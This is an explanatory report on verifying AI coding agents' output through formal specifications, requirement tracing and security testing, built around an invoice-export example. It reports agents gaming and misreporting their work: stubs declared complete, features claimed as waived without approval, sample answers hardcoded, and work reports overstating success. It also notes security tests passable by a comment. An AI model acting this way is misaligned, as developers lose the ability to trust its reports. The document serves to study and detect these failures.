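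Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% if the tests had checked only that specifications accept valid inputs and outputs, so many of its errors were specifications that also accepted invalid ones.

Writing a specification also appears to be a separate skill from writing code. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Asking a model to review the specifications caught some of the faulty ones but not all. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications.

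In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 cases in which a model had written the contract and Verus had accepted the code. Only 42.3% of the contracts passed all three further checks, which looked for empty contracts, tried example inputs and outputs, and compared each contract with a reference. At least one check flagged 53.5%. Most of these were flagged only because an attempt to prove that they matched the reference failed, which doesn't establish that they were wrong. About 24% of all the contracts had a concrete counterexample or were proved empty.

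*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) likewise argues that equivalence proofs in general underrate models, because a good specification can fail when the prover is too weak. The 24% figure is also limited because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and the references aren't fully reliable. Wang and colleagues found probable defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they reviewed.

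A specification is especially risky when a model derives it from the code that the specification is meant to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. In 38 cases, GPT-5.4-mini's specification repeated the program's mistake, so the faulty program passed verification. In another 25, the program passed because the specification was too weak. An agent that derived a contract from the invoice export's code could copy its error and specify that March ends at 00:00 on March 31, and the proof would succeed.

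Tests can help here because a developer can run them against the specification as well as the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports postconditions from Claude Opus 4.5 that verified in Dafny but failed such tests. For the export, the developer could supply a March file that lacks an invoice from the 31st and check that the specification rejects it. Like other tests, this check catches only the mistakes that someone thinks to try.

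### Verified systems and their cost

The largest of these efforts concerns xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help prove properties of its kernel, the core that controls the hardware and runs other programs. They proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The proof covers several processors working at once and power failures at any moment. Their work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

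The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds, because a system that never prints anything would satisfy it. It doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. It also assumes that the proof checker and the researchers' model of the hardware are correct.

The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or roughly 240 for each line of code. For comparison, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) cites the human-written proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. The two projects proved different things, so comparing them doesn't measure how much work AI saves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who designed the overall proof themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

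Small programs cost far less to verify. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program for a tool that writes specifications for existing C code and tries to verify them. The paper contrasts this with five months of manual work on a parser for security certificates, but that was a different and probably much harder program.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. Some defects survived verification. One encoder worked for only one of its possible settings, and a function that derives encryption keys passed every proof even though parts of its result were in the wrong order. Known input-output examples, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught defects that the proofs had not revealed.

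### Will proof become cheap enough for ordinary software?

Kleppmann's *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* gives three reasons for that prediction. Models may soon write proofs without human help, which would remove most of the cost of verification. Reviewing AI-written code by hand uses up much of the time saved by generating it, whereas a proof could let people use the code without reading it. And a model's tendency to invent plausible nonsense matters less in proofs, because the proof checker rejects invalid ones.

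The third reason is the strongest because it holds however unreliable the model is. Because of it, nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof for xv6, though somebody does have to read the theorem.

The usual objection is that formal proof shifts the difficulty to the specification. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, points out that a proof cannot show that the specification is right, and that writing one requires knowing exactly what you want. A developer who asks for "a month" of invoices may not have thought about time zones, but a formal contract has to specify how they are handled. Agarwal and colleagues expect specification to become the bottleneck as models get better at writing code and proofs.

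The benchmark results support this reply for short functions, where agents can now prove that code meets most sound specifications but still often write faulty specifications. For whole projects, proof itself is still an obstacle. Proof therefore makes most sense where the specification is much simpler than the code and an error would be serious. Sorting is a good example, since the same two short conditions define a correct result for any algorithm. Proof is poorly suited to a web page whose requirements change every week.

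### Which of the five failures can proof address?

| Failure in the invoice export | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Last day lost (correctness) | The file contains exactly the month's invoices | Whether the contract uses the time zone the developer meant |
| Currency filter idle (completeness) | Every row is in the requested currency | Functions missing from the specification too |
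| No ownership check (security) | Every row belongs to the caller | Attacks outside the specification or the model of the system |
| One query per invoice (performance) | The export never sends more than two queries | How long the queries take on a real database |
| Date function rewritten (scope) | The old and new functions return the same dates | Whether the request called for a rewrite |

Formal proof is best suited to checking correctness. It can also expose a missing function or a known kind of security hole if someone has written down the requirement. Performance proofs are rarer, and Khachaturov lists performance among the properties that are difficult or impossible to formalise. A proof can show that code stays within a limit on steps or queries, but waiting time depends on the hardware, data and other users.

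A formal proof usually can't show that a change stayed within scope, because an ordinary contract describes the finished code, not the change. Proving that the old and new date functions are equivalent would show that the rewrite broke nothing, but not whether anyone requested it.

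## How can you tell whether everything requested was built?

Tests and proofs check only the requirements that somebody has written down, so a function missing from both the code and the checks goes unnoticed. For example, the agent's test of the invoice export never specifies a currency, so it didn't detect that the currency filter was unused.

A test can use the currency option without checking that it works. Suppose the agent adds a test that requests the March export in euros and checks only that the site returns a file without an error. That test would pass even if the export accepted the option and then ignored it.

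The usual measures of test quality are little help in finding missing features. A coverage report lists the lines that no test ran, so it can't list a currency filter that nobody wrote. In mutation testing, a mutant of the export that ignores the caller's currency doesn't count towards the score, because it behaves exactly like the original.

The risk is greater when the agent writes the tests as well as the code, because both depend on the same reading of the request. An agent that overlooks the filter when planning the code will probably overlook it when planning the tests.

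### Tracing each requirement to a result

A checker can find missing parts through what engineers call requirement tracing, which starts from the request instead of the code. The checker splits the request into requirements small enough to pass or fail on their own and finds the code that implements each one. For each requirement, the checker then runs the program and looks for a result that would be different if that requirement had not been implemented.

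For the invoice export, the checker could create a customer with three invoices from mid-March, two in euros and one in dollars, and one euro invoice from mid-April.

| Requirement | Code that carries it out | Request | Expected result | Result from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export is a CSV file | The step that writes the file | March | A table that opens in a spreadsheet | As expected |
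| It contains only the chosen month | The dates in the database query | March | No April invoice | As expected |
| It contains only the chosen currency, if the caller names one | None: the code reads the currency but never uses it | March, euros | Two rows | Three rows |
| It contains every currency, if the caller names none | None needed | March | Three rows | As expected |

The unused filter shows up in the third row, where the checker finds no filtering code and one row too many in the file. The fourth row passes because the filter does nothing. A checker who wrote a single row for "optional currency filter" and tested it without a currency would have marked the whole requirement as done.

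The result matters more than the code column, because an agent could fill in the third row by pointing to the line that reads the currency, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. The table shows only whether each requested function exists, not whether it works in every case. The second row passes on one mid-month result even though the export loses the last day of the month.

Rows like these become acceptance tests when the person who made the request agrees that passing them means the work is done. These tests need checking too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the tests for each new requirement to fail before that requirement is built and pass afterwards. The weak euro test would still satisfy that rule, because it fails while the endpoint doesn't exist and passes once it does.

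Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *SWE-Clar*. For each task, they prepared a version of the program that deliberately breaks one requirement and confirmed that the tests for that requirement reject it. For example, a version of the invoice export that ignores the currency would pass the weak euro test, revealing that the test is inadequate. The researchers also confirmed that the tests accept a second correct version, to guard against tests that are too narrow.

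### Searching for stubs and unused options

Some omissions leave traces in the code, such as stubs, which are functions that don't do their job. A stub may have an empty body, always return the same answer, or contain a comment such as "in a real implementation" in place of the work. A text search can find the comments, and static analysis can find empty bodies and values that the code stores but never reads. If the export stores the currency in a local variable and never reads it, many static analysis tools will report it. Most will miss it if the agent put the currency in a settings object that other code could read, or wrote it to a log.

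A checker can catch those cases by running the program on the same request with and without an option and comparing the results. For the customer with two currencies, the euro file and the unfiltered file should differ, but the agent's code produces identical files. A tool can repeat this for every option a program lists, without needing an expected value for each. Someone still has to choose data for which the option should change the result, and some options, such as one that shows progress messages, correctly leave the output unchanged.

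Stub searches also flag functions that are short for good reason. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested a stub search on C++ code from four models small enough to run on a laptop (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The models wrote functions for 166 sections of public requirements documents, and the search classified about 28% of the functions as stubs. Two people then checked a sample of 100 functions by hand. The search had flagged 60 of them, but one person agreed with only 39 of those flags and the other with 49, so the 28% is probably too high.

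One of these models had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. The model described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, then wrote a function that contained only comments and a statement returning "true".

Those rates are weak evidence about frontier agents, which are far more capable and usually run their code before submitting it. But frontier agents also deliver code with parts that do nothing. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on building or extending other AI agents. Ten of the tasks required adding capabilities to an existing product. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered a patch for these tasks, some of the new capabilities were absent, never called or only partly working. One patch for OpenWiki, a documentation tool, passed every automatic validity check but left four of its five required kinds of output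 empty in every hidden test case.

Reading the code would not have been enough to find such failures. In the tasks that required a complete new agent, Wang and colleagues had a language model score the source code without running it. With the weakest builder excluded, the model gave an average code score of 44.2 to programs that scored zero when run and 45.8 to programs that scored above zero.

The builders in those tasks could test their work on two sample cases. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases that covered more of the written requirements. One had the answers to both samples written into its code. A model also graded the hidden cases, so the exact scores are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

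### Ten utilities, eleven idle options

A careful process can still miss omissions, as Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) found in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities in C, from about 400 to nearly 20,000 lines long. The agents used the manuals as the specification and were not allowed to run the original programs or read their source code.

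The process was a form of requirement tracing. An agent turned each manual into a checklist with one entry per documented behaviour and wrote tests for each, adding the original project's public tests where they existed. Other agents planned the program and wrote it one entry at a time. A fresh agent then audited the result against the manual and the checklist, and sent it back if anything was missing. Security audits followed. A program counted as complete only when it had passed all its tests, every entry was accounted for and the auditor had approved it.

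The utility "less" displays long text one screen at a time. The agents' version read and stored eleven command-line options that the rest of the program never used. This problem remained after four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Shafique and colleagues explain that some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The design correctly specified that several options needed a way to scroll the text gradually, but no agent built one.

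The build tool "make" reads a project's instructions and runs compilers and other commands in the right order to turn source code into a working program. The agents' version of make passed all of their own tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

The researchers found this out by using it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. These builds exposed several missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to fix. Large projects are useful tests because their build instructions combine features in ways that the agents' checklist did not cover. The result is also easy to check, since the project either builds or doesn't. But a successful build doesn't test features that the project doesn't use.

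More auditing helped only partly. The search tool "grep" lacked a documented option, which four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's own tests all missed before a later audit found the omission. Audits also reported omissions that did not exist. One reported that grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although a negative limit means no limit according to the manual. An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

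Shafique and colleagues tested the finished programs on random input and found five distinct crashes or hangs in the agents' versions and 19 in the human-written ones. This is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of completeness, because an option that does nothing cannot crash. The agents' version of the file-transfer program "tnftp" avoided one crash because, unlike the original, it silently discards accented letters and other characters outside basic English text when a user types them at its prompt. The manual doesn't mention such characters, so handling them wasn't a requirement, but some users would notice.

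The study covers one model and ten programs with unusually good documentation, and it doesn't count all the features that were missing during development. It shows that a checklist, a large test suite and repeated audits can all miss the same omission, but not how often this happens.

### When the work report is false

Unfinished work and false reporting are separate failures, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. An agent could leave out the currency filter and say so, in which case the developer knows what remains to be done. It could also build the filter correctly but claim to have run twelve tests when it ran one, which leaves the developer with less evidence that the code works than the report suggests. The worst combination is a missing filter and a report that says it works, because the developer then has no reason to look for the problem.

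Some agents in the utilities study declared a feature complete when they had written only a stub or part of it. Others skipped a feature and said it had been waived, although neither the plan nor the person in charge had approved a waiver.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents in public projects. The researchers began with cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session's records and could classify 339 of the claims.

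| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent said that all changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still lacked the requested dropdown |
| It misreported an observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
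| It attached evidence to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said that its fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested an older version |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims had more than one problem. Of the claims that overstated success, 110 described work as complete when an identifiable part was missing. Another 71 described behaviour that failed under some condition, and 56 treated an intermediate step, such as passing a test that used a stand-in for the real service, as proof that the whole feature worked.

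In a case much like the unused currency filter, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never took effect.

The 69.3% applies to false claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users probably notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation of why a feature works, so the true mix of false claims may differ.

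To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and examined one work report from each. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The true share could be higher than 37%, because the records were sometimes not enough to check a claim and the researchers may have overlooked others. A report with one wrong number counts the same as a report of a fix that doesn't work, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the researchers don't present the figure as an estimate for coding agents in general.

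Wang and colleagues found a lower rate in AgentSWE, but they counted only claims of completion that the agent's own records contradicted. They found such claims in 6 of 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improvements to existing agents. The records did not contradict any report that admitted partial failure, which suggests that claims of full success need more checking than admissions of trouble, though there were only nine cases.

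A tool can do part of this checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the records of the session up to that point. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, its macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

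F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, precision was 90.93% and recall 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Faithful claims were far more common and easier to classify, and their F1 was 97.21%, so macro-F1 was 93.06%. For a developer, recall on unfaithful claims is more informative than macro-F1 because it is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector caught. The published percentages imply that the sample had 484 unfaithful claims, and that the detector missed 63 of them and raised 42 false alarms.

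Those results depend on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. They also excluded claims they could not settle from the records, which are likely to be the hardest ones. The detector reads records and does not run the code, so it cannot find a fault that left no trace in the session. It also checks only the claims in the agent's report. If the agent never mentions the currency filter, there is no false claim to detect, and only the requirement table will show the omission.

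A developer can use the report as a checklist. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success include the version it applies to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, and what remains unchecked. For the export, an honest claim would be "the March file matched three euro invoices; I have not tested the currency filter".

### Requirements that come late or not at all

A requirement table can only be as complete as the request it is based on. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters using 100 tasks based on freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client only before starting work. It succeeded only if its software passed every acceptance test.

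Given incomplete requests, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions and 49% when it could. It completed 75% when it received the full requirements at the start, so asking questions closed about 62% of the gap. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions. The 6% figure may overstate the value of understanding the client's business, because the agents also had to find out technical details such as how the tests would call the software. A language model also played the client, and a human client might answer less fully.

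The same study tested each agent's understanding of the requirements by asking about them in a separate session that could not influence the code. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong, the code passed 34% to 68% of the time. A developer could therefore ask the agent to explain each row of the table before it starts to code, and treat a wrong answer as a warning. The agent may still fail to build a requirement that it explained correctly.

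Some requirements arrive after the work has begun. Feng and colleagues tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a simulated user added requirements in stages, and they reran the earlier tests at every stage. When the user also reported faults, the models completed 64.1% of the tasks on average. But they fully repaired only 15.4% of failed stages within two rounds of correction. Fixing one requirement often left others unmet, and 11.4% of the requirements that had worked at one stage failed at a later check. The developer therefore has to recheck every requirement in the table whenever the code changes.

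Code that meets current requirements can make later ones harder to add. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents a follow-up task on code written by either a person or an agent. Both versions had passed the same existing tests. The agents did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The study used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and each model attempted each task only once.

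Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either had not checked the feature the way a user would reach it or had checked a substitute, such as an internal function. If the agent eventually writes a currency filter for the export, a test that calls the filter directly could pass even if the endpoint never uses it. The checker should request the file from the address customers use and count the rows.

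## How can you tell whether working code is secure?

Functional tests check that a program works when used as permitted, but secure code must also block forbidden uses, which feature requests rarely list. The developer who asked for the invoice export described what a customer should receive but didn't mention what to withhold from other people. A tester could request every month in every currency as the rightful customer, find every row correct, and still not know what happens when someone else sends the same request.

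Attackers also choose their inputs, so a low failure rate on typical requests gives little protection. An attacker can find a request that fails and send it repeatedly.

### Customer B requests customer A's invoices

A tester can look for the missing ownership check with two customers and one invoice:

1. Create customers A and B, and give A an invoice dated 12 March.
2. Log in as A and request A's March export. The file should contain the invoice.
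3. Log in as B and request B's own March export. The site should return a valid file with no invoices in it.
4. Stay logged in as B and repeat A's request exactly, with A's customer number in the address. The site should refuse, and its reply should contain nothing from A's invoice.

The agent's export fails the test at step 4, because B receives A's file. Steps 2 and 3 rule out refusals unrelated to ownership. If the address contained a typo or B's login didn't work, the site would refuse the request at step 4 and the test would pass without checking ownership.

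Step 4 checks the contents of the reply because a program can report an error and still do the damage. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-deletion test from an older benchmark. The test looks for the expected error message but never checks that the protected file is still there.

The tester should also confirm that the test can fail, by adding a bug to the code as in mutation testing. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, a study of network software, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for every attack by switching off one defence at a time in secure programs they had written. For the export, the tester would delete the ownership check from the repaired code and expect step 4 to fail again.

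Even a sound test covers only one route to the data. B might reach the same invoice by changing an invoice number on another page, so that page needs its own test.

### What other security checks can and cannot see

Many security scanners are static analysis tools that trace data through a program. They start at a source, a place where outside data enters the program, such as the address of a web request. They follow the data to a sink, an operation where malicious data can do harm, such as a database query. If the data reaches the sink without passing through a step that the tool recognises as making it safe, the tool reports a flaw.

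This method is good at finding SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input. Suppose the export pasted the customer number from the web address into its query text. An attacker could send "17 OR 1=1" instead of 17, and the database could return every customer's invoices, because 1=1 is true for every invoice. A scanner would flag the outside data entering the query text. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the number to the database separately so it cannot be run as a command.

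If the agent's export already uses a parameterised query, the scanner may find nothing, even though B can still send A's number. The vulnerable and repaired exports pass the same value along the same path to the same query, but the repaired one first compares the customer number with the caller's account. A pattern scanner can miss this flaw because it looks for dangerous code, not for a missing check.

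The scanner also can't determine whether an ownership check is needed. A public price list doesn't need one, and the company's accountants may need to open any customer's invoices. A team can write a custom rule that reports every invoice query that lacks a prior ownership check, but only if someone already knows the access policy.

Other checks look in different places.

| Check | What it does | What it misses | Does it find the missing ownership check? |
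|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow analysis | Traces outside data to risky operations | Missing rules, and paths that the tool cannot follow | Rarely, without a custom rule |
| Dependency scanning | Compares the outside packages a program uses with lists of known vulnerabilities | Unpublished flaws, and the team's own code | No |
| Secret scanning | Searches the code for passwords and keys | Secrets that resemble ordinary text | No |
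| Fuzzing | Sends large amounts of random or altered input and reports crashes and hangs | Wrong behaviour that looks normal | No, unless someone adds a rule about who may see what |
| Security test | Carries out a chosen attack and checks that it fails | Attacks that nobody chose | Yes, with two customers |
| Penetration test | Has a skilled person or an automated attacker look for ways in | Whatever the attacker lacks the time or skill to find | Probably |

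A fuzzer logged in as B might even generate A's customer number and receive A's invoices, but it would not report a problem, because the site returned a well-formed file and nothing crashed. Running the program with a sanitizer helps fuzzing detect more memory errors, which matters most in C and C++, but it would not catch this flaw because showing B the wrong invoices is not a memory error.

A penetration tester isn't limited to a fixed list of attacks and can consider what the program is for. Theori, a security company that sells an automated alternative to human testing, gives the example of an online shop that accepts a negative number of items. It argues that human testers can find such flaws, but not at scale. If a penetration test finds nothing, the program may be secure or the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

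### Why a program must pass both kinds of test

A program that does nothing resists every attack. An export that refused every request would keep A's invoices from B, but also from A. Researchers therefore increasingly use a joint measure, which counts a program as a success only if the same version passes all its functional and security tests.

Suppose ten agents each write the export. Eight versions work, and three of those check ownership. The two that don't work refuse everyone, so they also resist the attack. The functional rate is 80% and the security rate is 50%, but the joint rate, which counts versions that both work and resist the attack, is 30%.

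A developer who has already run the functional tests may instead want the share of working versions that are secure, which here is 3/8, or 37.5%. Multiplying this share by the functional rate gives the joint rate: 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues used the joint measure to test six agents on code with a history of security problems. They started from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their companies' Java code. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks, 450 in total. The smallest task is to rewrite the functions that contained the flaw, the next is to rewrite the whole file, and the largest is to rebuild a bigger part of the project, or all of it if the project is small.

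The instructions describe what the code must do but don't mention security. The agent can build and run the project, and hidden functional and security tests check its work. Each agent tried each task once.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of functional solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
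| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi K3 completed the most tasks but produced the fewest secure solutions. Even with the best model, 297 of the 410 solutions that passed the functional tests were vulnerable. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a solution that was both working and secure.

One of Kimi K3's solutions shows how careful testing can miss a security hole. The agent rebuilt a service that imports settings from uploaded files in YAML, a text format. It wrote 33 checks of its own and, while testing, fixed a problem with damaged files. Its code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its parser would create any type of program object named in an uploaded file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded, some by creating files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted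 version of the same parser and passed both the functional and the security tests.

Larger tasks lowered the functional rate but not the joint rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that when the gap is small, the surrounding code can lead an agent to reproduce the original design, including its flaw. Their experts examined 20 failures from each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory. Memorised solutions usually raise benchmark scores, but they could lower them here.

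These rates don't show how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general, because every task comes from a place where earlier code had a security flaw. For the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured complicated fixes in large projects. The tests target one known vulnerability per task, so a solution that passes may contain others. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was both tested and used to help write the tests and instructions. It came third on the joint measure, so there is no sign that this gave it a large advantage.

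### Security tests that a comment could pass

The public vulnerabilities came from an existing collection with its own tests, but the experts judged those tests unfit for grading. Many of the tests checked the source code instead of attacking the program. Some searched the repaired file for a particular word or error message, so an agent could leave the vulnerability unfixed and still pass by putting the right words in a comment, which in one case took only a single line.

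The experts and a coding agent rewrote the tests for 226 of these vulnerabilities. Each new security test had to attack the running program and observe the result. The researchers ran each set of tests on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code. The fixed version had to pass all the tests, while the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. The rewritten tests met these conditions for 215 of the 226 vulnerabilities.

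The researchers then checked whether code could pass their security tests without being fixed. They pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, which left the program's behavior unchanged. If this version passed the tests, they dropped the task. A developer can do the same with the invoice export by adding the ownership check as a comment and confirming that the test of B's request still fails.

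The researchers also ran their tests on the projects without filling in the missing code. The tests count an unreachable program as a failure, so the unfinished projects failed both sets of tests on 754 of 762 candidate tasks. Most of the eight exceptions were services that couldn't start, so the attacks on them failed. They removed those tasks, along with the others based on the same vulnerabilities.

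### The weaknesses that agents almost never avoided

The joint rate, pooled over all six models, varied widely by type of weakness. It was highest for memory safety, at 34.3%. It was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly, and 0.7% (one success in 144 attempts) for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold.

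One of the request forgery tasks came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. Users can give LocalAI an address to fetch a model's settings from, and the address can point to a file on the server itself. The original developers fixed the vulnerability by allowing only files inside the models folder. None of the six agents added this restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, which included requests for the server's list of user accounts.

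Seven vulnerabilities in the benchmark are the same type as the flaw in the invoice export, where a user can reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. Of 126 attempts at the tasks involving them, 124 produced working code, but only 25 produced code that was also secure.

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents usually add a defence when it is part of writing good code, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading from it. Agents are much less likely to add a rule that depends on who will use the program and what those people are allowed to see.

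The LocalAI instructions told the agent to read the file at the given address but did not limit which files it could read. Some of the lowest scores may therefore reflect incomplete specifications as much as poor code. The code would still be dangerous to deploy, because it could let strangers read the server's files.

A general reminder helps with some of these weaknesses. The researchers reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Functional rates changed by about three points at most. Most solutions still failed, and information exposure and server-side request forgery still had some of the lowest rates.

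### Why the published rates differ so much

Veracode (2026), a company that sells code scanning, reported in October that 18 models had produced secure code on an average of 62% of its tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared the top score of 73%. The tasks cover four classes of weakness, with very different pass rates:

- **Weak cryptography:** 87%
- **SQL injection:** 84%
- **Cross-site scripting**, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers: 18%
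- **Log injection**, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records: 13%

The simple average of these four rates is 50.5%, so the 62% must come from different weights or a different set of models. Part of the rise Veracode reports, from 56% in July to 62%, may also come from comparing different groups of models, because the July figure, from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), covers more than 100 models over four rounds of testing.

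The 62% and the 25.1% measure different things. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025) reports that Veracode began the series by asking models to complete short pieces of code that had both a secure and an insecure solution. Veracode's July tests used models without the tools that coding agents have. The only scores in its October table are for security and syntax, meaning whether the code is well formed, so a model could score well by writing secure code that does the wrong thing. Veracode describes the code's functionality as nearly perfect but gives no score for it in that table.

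Five models appear in both studies. Veracode gives GPT-5.6 Sol a security pass rate of 70%, compared with 25.8% in the Last Secure Code Benchmark when functionality is ignored. For Kimi K3, the figures are 58% and 18.2%. Which study reports the higher rate depends on the vulnerability. The benchmark's joint rate for SQL injection was 19.4%, far below Veracode's 84%, but its joint rate for cross-site scripting was 31.5%, above Veracode's 18%. The five models rank in the same order in both studies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. A model's rank may therefore hold across studies even when its pass rate differs widely, though five models are too few to settle the matter.

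Veracode warns against reading its rate as the share of vulnerable code in real projects, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026). Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* quotes one of its founders recommending a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanning over a leading model with no verification. The published pass rates can't support that advice because they measure models without scanning.

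Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports how many flaws Theori found when it scanned 27 small applications that five models had written from scratch and one large website program that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Xint is Theori's automated penetration testing product, and the report ends by recommending it.

The scans produced 8,827 detections. Removing duplicates left 513 distinct findings, and Theori confirmed 434 of them, or 85%. Those 434 are only 4.9% of the original detections, but that figure doesn't measure the scanner's precision because most of the discarded detections were repeats of the same flaws. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* scanned programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data, and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI had identified were exploitable.

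It is unclear what "confirmed" means for Theori's 434 findings. Xint's download page describes every finding as "proven exploitable", but according to the report's caveats, researchers checked the findings against the source code and did not run them as live attacks. It is safer to rely on the report's weaker description.

The 434 findings do not give a failure rate either, because Theori had no count of the places where a flaw could have occurred. It had no human-written applications for comparison. It also had no independent list of flaws, so nobody can tell how many the scanner missed. The large application accounts for 238 of the findings.

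Resource exhaustion flaws, such as letting anyone send unlimited requests, made up 21% of the findings, and faulty access control made up 20%. In the applications written from scratch, 11 of the 23 most severe findings were exposed secrets, such as a default key that would let an attacker forge a login. A secret scanner could find some of these with little effort.

Access control flaws made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in the large one. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, says that models now handle flaws visible in a single line but struggle with those that require understanding the whole system. Checking that a user owns a post is simple in one place, but a large application may need such checks at hundreds of addresses. This explanation is plausible but not established,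 because the study included only one large application.

### Does it help to give the agent security tests?

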